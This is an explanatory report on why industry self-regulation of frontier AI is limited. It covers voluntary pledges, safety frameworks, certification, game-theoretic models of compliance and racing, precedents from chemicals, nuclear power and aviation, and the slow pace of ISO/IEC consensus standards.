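# The limits of industry self-regulation for AI: slow consensus standards and uneven enforcement

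## What does it mean for AI companies to regulate themselves?

Industry self-regulation means that companies in an industry write the rules for their own conduct, check whether they follow them and deal with breaches themselves. Advertisers, stockbrokers, toy makers and payday lenders have all tried some version of it. AI developers rely on it heavily, especially in the United States, where Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable models. They publish policies on their models' dangerous abilities, sign pledges, fund a joint association, sit on standards committees and pay auditors to inspect them.

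Any regulator, public or private, has to write rules, check what companies do, and penalize breaches. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes by the consumer-policy committee of the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, defines self-regulation using the same three jobs. Firms in a self-regulating group may do all of this work themselves or share it with government, an arrangement called co-regulation. It helps to consider each job separately because few schemes do all three equally well. For example, an industry can have detailed rules but no inspector, or an inspector who has no power to act on a bad result.

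Lawyers have long objected that a private group that makes, interprets and enforces its own rules combines powers that constitutions separate. According to a literature survey on FindLaw, the potential for abuse may become intolerable where the rules affect third parties. This concern applies to AI because most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no dealings with its developer.

### The frontier and the few companies on it

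Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Where the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading developers in 2023 mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than the then-current industry frontier. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as the models to exceed. American state bills tend to use a fixed threshold instead, often the amount of computation used to train a model, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules.

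Few companies can build frontier AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint non-profit, admits only firms that can prove they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy these models at scale. Its *Membership* page lists six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, with Nvidia and xAI in place of Amazon and Microsoft. A larger group of twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, has its own safety framework.

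Agreement is easier among a small number of companies, and the OECD lists having few participants among the conditions that help a self-regulation scheme succeed. AI developers also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. But a developer that cuts corners keeps the savings and shares the damage with its competitors. The paper therefore predicts that developers will take much less care than would be efficient.

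Concentration also leaves few people able to challenge the companies. The OECD warns that when a handful of firms dominate a scheme's management, it may come to favour them. In its 23 cases, consumer organisations and other civil society groups played only a minor part. Legislators have also weakened their proposals. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement, and CSIS links such changes to pressure from stakeholders, including AI companies.

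In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to block access by non-citizens to two Anthropic models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes published two months earlier, was therefore too strong in claiming that no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment, although an export rule is a blunt substitute for a safety regulator.

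### The forms that self-regulation takes

The form of self-regulation with the least outside involvement is a company's own safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its frontier models for severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic has one, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and by February 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had theirs as well. The company decides which risks count, chooses the tests, reports on itself and can revise the policy alone.

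A joint voluntary commitment is a promise that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation. Signatories of the 2026 Accord promise internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review the findings. The administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outside organizations can also draft such commitments. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, wrote the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

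The Frontier Model Forum is the main example of an industry body. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists its mandates as identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping people share information. These mandates do not include inspecting or penalising members.

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee adopts once no important party still objects. The best-known one in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the certification body BSI (2026) describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run its AI work, so the standard does not limit what a model may be able to do. Following it is optional unless a customer's contract or a law requires it.

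Companies can also pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet a standard. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Auditors also return after certification. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. The auditor can withdraw the certificate if the company falls short. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the certificate covers the company's management system without establishing that any particular model is safe.

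Whether certification counts as self-regulation depends on the definition. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they are in use, limits the term to schemes in which the participants set the standards and enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. It excludes accredited laboratories and independent auditors, so paid certification falls just outside the definition. This stricter usage is helpful because it isolates the case in which nobody outside the industry sets the standards, checks compliance or enforces the rules.

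### From private rules to law

These forms range from purely private rules through co-regulation to law. The OECD borrows five labels for the state's role in self-regulation. Self-regulation is tacit when the state gives little explicit support but may still have influence in the background. It is facilitated when the state openly supports a scheme that has no statute behind it, as with the White House pledges. It is devolved when the law grants powers to a self-regulatory body, and delegated when a public authority hands over the job of carrying out its own statutory duties. It is co-operative when the regulator and companies work together to run a statutory regime.

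AI does not yet have an industry body with regulatory powers delegated by government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

| Form | Example | Who writes the rules | Who checks conduct | Who punishes a breach |
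|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company, sometimes with testers it invites | The company |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Members, as best practices | Outside its mandates | Outside its mandates |
| Joint voluntary commitment | White House Accord, 2026 | Companies and government | The companies and the auditors they hire | Nobody formally |
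| Consensus standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | A committee | The user of the standard, or a certifier | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires the standard |
| Auditor's certificate | Schellman's certificate for Anthropic | The standards committee | A paid auditor | The auditor, by withdrawing the certificate |
| Co-regulation | FINRA, in finance | The industry body, with government approval | The industry body | The industry body, with a public agency behind it |
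| Law | California's S.B. 53 | The legislature, though each company writes its own framework | The company, which must disclose its measures | The state |

Even where the law requires safety rules, companies still write some of them. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to have and publish a safety framework, but the developer decides much of what goes in it. Government can also take on one part of regulation without the others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal office, tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the government has set no rule that the models must pass.

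Voluntary promises are also subject to the law. In American advertising, the industry's own review body refers companies that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, which may then take action. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the agency has repeatedly signalled that it can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI-specific statute. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and has an interest in recommending them, but its central distinction between letting officials look at a model and answering to a standard is sound. It is uncertain how strong the legal backstop would be in practice. Duball observed that Trump did not include the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

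### The case for letting companies do it

Defenders of self-regulation argue first that the people who build a model understand it better than any official. The OECD counts the use of industry expertise in writing rules among the features that make schemes work. Developers can also examine a model during training and long before release, while outsiders see it at that stage only if the developer lets them. The federal testing agreements are voluntary, as is the framework for pre-release access that a presidential order created in June 2026. A statute could partly solve the access problem by giving inspectors a right of entry, but expertise is harder to create by law.

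Another argument for self-regulation is flexibility. Wildeford points out that regulators would have to write rules for harms that nobody has studied well and require safeguards that are still at an early stage of development. A bad rule can be hard to undo. He cites the American law on environmental review, under which a full impact statement sometimes takes more than four or five years and has delayed clean-energy projects that environmentalists want. Proposals for AI legislation can also become outdated. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had helped make an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete, though Congress had never tried them.

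Voluntary rules can also be a trial run for law. The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. Wildeford describes the usual sequence, in which single companies write internal policies, governments and industry turn these into joint pledges, the workable parts become normal practice, and legislators make them binding if too many firms hold out. Aviation followed this sequence, as did the US toy industry, which wrote a safety standard in 1976 that later passed to a consensus committee and became a mandatory federal rule in 2012.

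AI shows signs of the same sequence. Safety frameworks began as company documents, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. This supports the idea of a trial run, but it also suggests that companies' early choices can limit what legislators later ask of them.

A voluntary practice may have legal force before any statute adopts it. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford argues that once most developers run a certain test before release, a developer that skips it and causes harm is easier to sue.

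The general evidence for these advantages is limited. Most of the OECD's 23 case studies had no independent evaluation, and the selection left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective. The report does mention one failure, in which British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012 but a government survey the following year found that they did not fully comply. The cases therefore show that self-regulation can work, but not how often it does.

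### Four complaints

Critics who call self-regulation slow and supporters who praise its flexibility are describing different forms of it. One company can rewrite its safety framework quickly, but a committee of competitors must first resolve every serious objection. Toy safety took 36 years to go from the first standard to the mandatory rule, and aviation also had decades. Wildeford doubts that there will be as much time for AI.

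Critics also say that self-regulation is vague. The OECD notes that drafters may have to weaken a scheme to win broad support. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the 2026 Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic and would profit from stricter demands for accredited auditors. The criticism does not depend on that interest, and Duball's report also describes the assessment requirements as broad.

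Self-regulation also lacks sanctions. A company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes and may face no penalty. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford, who describes the case, allows that the change may have been justified, but Google alone decided that it was.

The last complaint is that self-regulation is uneven, because companies write different rules, apply similar rules with different strictness, and can decline to join a scheme at all. A firm that stays out can free-ride, saving the cost of compliance while still benefiting if the scheme persuades a government not to regulate. Coverage is patchy even among the leading American companies, of which only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are both members of the Frontier Model Forum and signatories of the Accord.

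## When do rival companies keep rules they set for themselves?

A company that joins a scheme must still decide whether to follow its rules. Safety rules cost money and delay releases, so each developer would gain most by breaking them while its rivals obeyed. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when companies can hold each other to a rule without outside help.

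### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers agree to test every new model for a month before releasing it. If both keep the rule, each earns 10 per period. If both break it, each earns 6, because accidents and public distrust shrink the market. If only one breaks it, that developer earns 14 by releasing first, and its rival earns 4. Only the relative sizes of these invented numbers matter.

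| | Developer B keeps the rule | Developer B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A keeps the rule | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| Developer A breaks the rule | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In a single round, each company earns more by breaking the rule, whatever the other does. If B keeps the rule, A earns 14 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 6 by breaking it and 4 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both break the rule and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

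Real developers release models repeatedly, so a breach today can end cooperation later. Suppose each developer keeps the rule until it detects a breach by the other, then drops the rule for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar earned next period is worth to a developer today. A patient developer has a d close to 1.

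A developer that breaks the rule once gains 4 immediately. With probability q its rival finds out, and from the next period on the developer earns 6 instead of 10. A loss of 4 in every future period is worth 4d/(1 − d) today. Keeping the rule therefore pays only if

4 ≤ q × 4d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If detection is certain (q = 1), d must be at least 0.5. If rivals notice only one breach in four (q = 0.25), d must be at least 0.8. The thresholds are the same for a developer that plans to keep breaking the rule until its rival notices. Keeping the rule for ever is worth 100 to a developer with a d of 0.9. Breaking it until the rival notices is worth 68 if detection is certain, about 85 if q is 0.25, and about 115 if q is 0.05. The developer is equally patient in all three cases, but it breaks the rule in the last one because its rival would probably take a long time to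 notice.

The grim trigger is the harshest punishment available inside this game, since a developer can always guarantee itself a payoff of at least 6 by breaking the rule. Stronger enforcement needs better detection or an outside penalty. With q at 0.25, a fine of more than 16 would make keeping the rule better even in a single round, because the expected fine would exceed the gain of 4 from breaking it.

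To punish a breach this way, the wronged developer also has to give up its own safety testing, which loses it money and exposes the public to more risk. Both companies would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the rule. Patience does not guarantee cooperation either, because if each developer expects the other to break the rule, both will break it, however large d is.

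### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that both developers earn more when both obey, which may be false for some rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which unsafe development earned players more in every round, even when both chose it. Two players who always developed safely could expect 59 each over the whole race. Two who never did could expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so they would do better by both developing safely only if the risk of disaster exceeded about 13%. According to the paper's title, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development, so the company that is behind may be the most likely to break a rule.

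The game also leaves out newcomers. A third developer that never signed the agreement can earn the same profits as a signatory that breaks it. If the signatories respond by dropping the rule, they punish one another as well. Nash describes a similar opportunity to free-ride on American trade associations, whose lobbying can benefit firms that never join.

A winner-takes-all race weakens the threat of future punishment, because d also depends on the chance that the race will still be undecided in the next period. Suppose a developer values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's but sees a 20% chance that someone will have won the race by then. Its effective d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is too low to sustain the rule when q is 0.25.

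Shared reputation and the threat of legislation give companies a reason to be careful even if rivals never retaliate. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the consequences of carelessness, so a single company can still gain by leaving the effort to others.

Finally, the rule in the game is fixed and clear, but a real company can rewrite its rule instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2026. The company's rivals then have to judge whether the change counts as a breach.

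### Two models of an AI race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which three AI developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. In the main scenario, a racing developer would accept another month of delay only if it reduced risk 33 times as much as the developers would require if they decided together.

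In this model, one company achieves little by slowing down alone. If one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would cut it to 6%. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that the 2026 White House Accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

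Better safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model, but developers undo part of the benefit by racing faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability falls only to about 54%. Adding competitors can also speed up the race. Two developers would each use 11% of their computing power for capability research, three would use 50%, and four would use as much as the model allows. This increase depends on the assumption that adding a developer does not itself add risk. Without that assumption, each developer may do less capability research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

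Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure is 25% instead, the gap between racing and joint decisions shrinks, but a racing developer still demands about seven times as large a reduction in risk. A more important limitation is that each developer chooses one speed at the start and keeps to it. No developer can punish another later, so the model resembles the single round of the simple game and does not test whether a threat of retaliation could make a pledge hold.

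*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, so each can retaliate against the other. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both firms to always race, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

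This is the best theoretical argument that profit-seeking developers could restrain themselves without a government. It depends on firms believing that disaster is likely enough to threaten their own profits, and on how soon they learn of rivals' new models. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay before rivals find out lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead. At moderate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. In the simple game, q plays this role.

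### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

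The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified which activities companies should organise, but not how far to cut pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in an annual report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

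King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These firms were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

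Firms that polluted more than others in the same industry were more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection, where a scheme that cannot exclude or expose poor performers attracts the companies that most need its good name. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to belong, as expected of firms with valuable reputations. The heavier polluters may also have had an honest reason to join, since they had the most to learn.

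The study is good evidence that joining the programme did not make companies reduce their emissions faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. In the main comparison, members reduced their emissions relative to the rest of the industry more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

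The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and progress sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. They also say that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The industry later brought in outside checks. By 2002 it was replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared participating plants with others in a sample of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and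 Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

These results suggest that hiring an outside checker is not enough, and that what the checker examines probably matters too. A company can have a well-documented management system and still pollute heavily, and certificates for AI management systems have the same weakness. The trade body, now the American Chemistry Council, says nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities are under third-party audit. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) shows sulphur oxide emissions down 45% since 2017 and hazardous air pollutants up 2%, while 14% more facilities reported such pollutants. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures cannot show what the programme caused.

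### Nuclear power and peer inspection

American nuclear utilities built a much stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

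At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying site data, two weeks at the plant and another week or two reviewing their findings. INPO had a budget of about $99 million and paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

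INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, although no site had received one since the late 1980s. Weak plants also got help, including staff on loan from better ones.

A poor grade was embarrassing and also raised insurance costs, because the utilities' mutual insurance company charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance, and none had ever left.

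INPO was also backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO met the commission four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported persistent failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees had been asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the commission to shut the plant. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

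In the game, peer inspection raises q, while insurance and the regulator add penalties from outside. Utilities also had less to gain by breaking the rules. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's success partly to the small number of companies and to government regulation that reduced competition between them. Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry transformed its safety practices after Three Mile Island. The title fits because an accident at one utility could threaten all of them.

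The industry's safety record supports a favourable view of INPO but does not prove that INPO caused the improvement. The oil spill commission reports that the industry cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level and had far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns, and it gives INPO part of the credit. But every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, which encourages utilities to be frank with inspectors but prevents the public from judging the results.

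### Aviation and the reporting of mistakes

In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 they operated ten to twenty times as many flights and had four or five such accidents a year, according to the oil spill commission. Manufacturers and airlines wanted this improvement because fear of flying limited ticket sales.

Voluntary reporting helped the aviation industry learn about hazards before they caused crashes. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly, which gives people a reason to disclose their mistakes. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks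 to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits aviation's safety to shared safety data, cooperation among industry, labour and government, and an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety.

This arrangement avoids much of the problem in the game because it mainly serves to spread information and does not need to catch cheats. It also depends on compulsory rules. The regulator certifies aircraft, and European law requires aviation organisations to report certain incidents. Better aircraft and air traffic control also improved safety over the same decades, so the fall in accidents does not show how much voluntary reporting achieved.

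Aviation regulators also let engineers employed by manufacturers approve some technical data on their behalf. The oil spill commission praised this as a way to share scarce experts. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the US regulator's oversight of work it had delegated to Boeing.

### Where self-policing failed

Self-policing has worked badly where no strong regulator backed it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash wrote a voluntary plan for managing it, and the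 federal environmental agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed, releasing more than a billion gallons of the ash.

In offshore oil drilling, the American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The government then copied many of those standards into its regulations. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests that the rules and habits around a company can matter more than the company's character.

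### Which conditions for success hold in AI?

People who have studied or run these schemes largely agree about what makes them work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, names pressure from activist groups or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, stresses the personal involvement of chief executives, independence, and a concern with safety "and nothing else". Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. The table combines these ideas with the lessons of the game.

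| Condition | Nuclear power under INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies, nearly all inside the scheme | Yes, 26 utilities | No, about a tenth of firms | Few companies, but they belong to different schemes |
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Others can detect a breach | Yes, through peer inspection | Rarely, because companies assessed themselves | Only as far as each developer allows |
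| A breach costs the offender | Yes, through insurance and a regulator | Hardly | Little, unless the breach also violates a law |
| Companies gain little by outpacing each other | Yes, because regulation limited competition | No | No |
| Experts agree on how to measure safety | Largely | Partly, through emissions data | No |

AI developers most resemble the nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and they share a reputation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary schemes can make good use of developers' expertise and resources. The argument is most convincing for sharing information about accidents and near misses, which requires less sacrifice from a developer than delaying a product does.

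Inspection and penalties are missing for now, but developers and governments could create them. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan might provide both if it follows FINRA, its model in finance. Insurers could base premiums on inspection results, as the nuclear insurer does. Nuclear power also has special liability laws, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars have studied them as a precedent for handling liability for catastrophic AI accidents. An inspectorate run by developers without insurance, liability or a regulator behind it would lack much of what made INPO effective.

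Competition is harder to change. A nuclear utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose customers to a neighbouring utility, but an AI developer that took an extra month to fix a problem might lose them to a rival. Inspectors also need something definite to inspect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cautions that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes a plane airworthy.

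The oil industry's reaction to INPO shows how such differences can matter. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* found the INPO model intriguing but objected that drilling companies were more numerous than nuclear utilities, used more varied technology, had trade secrets to protect and faced greater antitrust risks if their executives acted together. AI developers are few, but the other objections apply to them to some degree. Antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, had already limited the penalties that the chemical association could impose. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise similar concerns. Gan notes that under US guidance, qualifying joint work on standards is judged by its overall effect on competition, and he suggests treating safety rules differently from agreements on prices or output.

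Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation may also make self-regulation look more effective than it is, because people tend to study these industries after they have become safe. Many reforms followed disasters. INPO was founded after the Three Mile Island accident, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds the same sequence in medicine, where the United States required approval of new drugs only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Early aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not reach full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

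Some AI leaders have asked for restraint before any comparable disaster has occurred. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics worry government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

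## Why does agreement by consensus take so long?

Companies usually agree on technical standards in committees that work by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run the best-known committees of this kind, including the one that produced ISO/IEC 42001. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote on a joint ISO/IEC committee. The national bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts, and many of these experts work for companies with a stake in the result.

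### What counts as consensus

A committee can reach consensus even if some members disagree. ISO/IEC (2026), the two organisations' joint rulebook, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also consider everyone's views and try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Nottingham, who writes about Internet standards, points out that US government policy and the EU regulation on standards do not require unanimity either. The EU regulation also governs the European standards for the AI Act.

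An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the affected interests maintains it at meetings with recorded minutes. The committee's leaders decide whether it meets that test. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record the objection and carry on. An objector therefore has no veto but can appeal. If the leaders doubt that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating countries can settle the matter.

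### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through six stages, sometimes after an optional preliminary one.

| Stage | What happens | Official time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Members study an idea that is not ready for a proposal | Lapses after 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair so decides |
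| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Countries comment on successive drafts until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks of comment per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and can ask for technical changes | 12-week vote |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

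A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and four or five of those countries must promise to provide experts. At the enquiry and approval stages, two-thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Committees can save time by skipping the committee stage, or by publishing straight after the enquiry vote if the draft passes without technical changes.

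A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The central office cancels projects that miss the deadline. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards body that predates the 2026 rules, gives nine months as the shortest route.

Procedure alone can use up much of the 36 months. With a single committee draft, the usual voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. Officials have up to 60 more weeks to report votes, compile comments, prepare texts and publish the result. A project that used all of this time would take nearly two years, not counting the time to write the first draft or settle disagreements.

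### Waiting for the other side to give in

A committee whose members want the same thing can finish quickly. Economists have studied what happens when members want different things since 1988, when Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* compared committees with open competition between rival standards. The paper treated the committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts each side and the first to give in loses. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) traces the idea to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals.

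Suppose two AI developers sit on a committee that must choose one method of testing models for dangerous abilities. Each already uses its own method. The developer whose method becomes the standard gains *a*. The one that concedes gains a smaller amount, *b*, because it has to rebuild its tests. Each developer loses *c* per month until one concedes. They cannot combine the two methods, and neither can pay the other to concede.

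Let λ be the rate at which the rival concedes, measured as a chance per month. If a developer holds out for a short time dt, it pays c × dt. In return, it has a chance of λ × dt that the rival will concede, which would make it better off by a − b. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the developer would certainly hold out. If it were smaller, the developer would concede immediately. For both developers to be willing to do either, the two must be equal:

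c = λ(a − b), so λ = c/(a − b).

Bulow uses the same condition in lecture notes on the war of attrition. Either developer may concede, so the deadlock ends at a rate of 2λ per month, and the expected delay is 1/(2λ), or (a − b)/(2c), months.

If winning is worth $120 million more than conceding and delay costs each developer $5 million a month, each concedes at a rate of 5/120, or about 4% a month. The expected delay is 120/(2 × 5) = 12 months. The deadlock has a 37% chance of lasting more than a year and a 14% chance of lasting more than two.

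On average, the developers gain nothing from this fight. A year of delay costs each of them $60 million, the same amount they gain on average from an even chance of winning the extra $120 million. If they had tossed a coin on the first day, each would have been $60 million better off on average.

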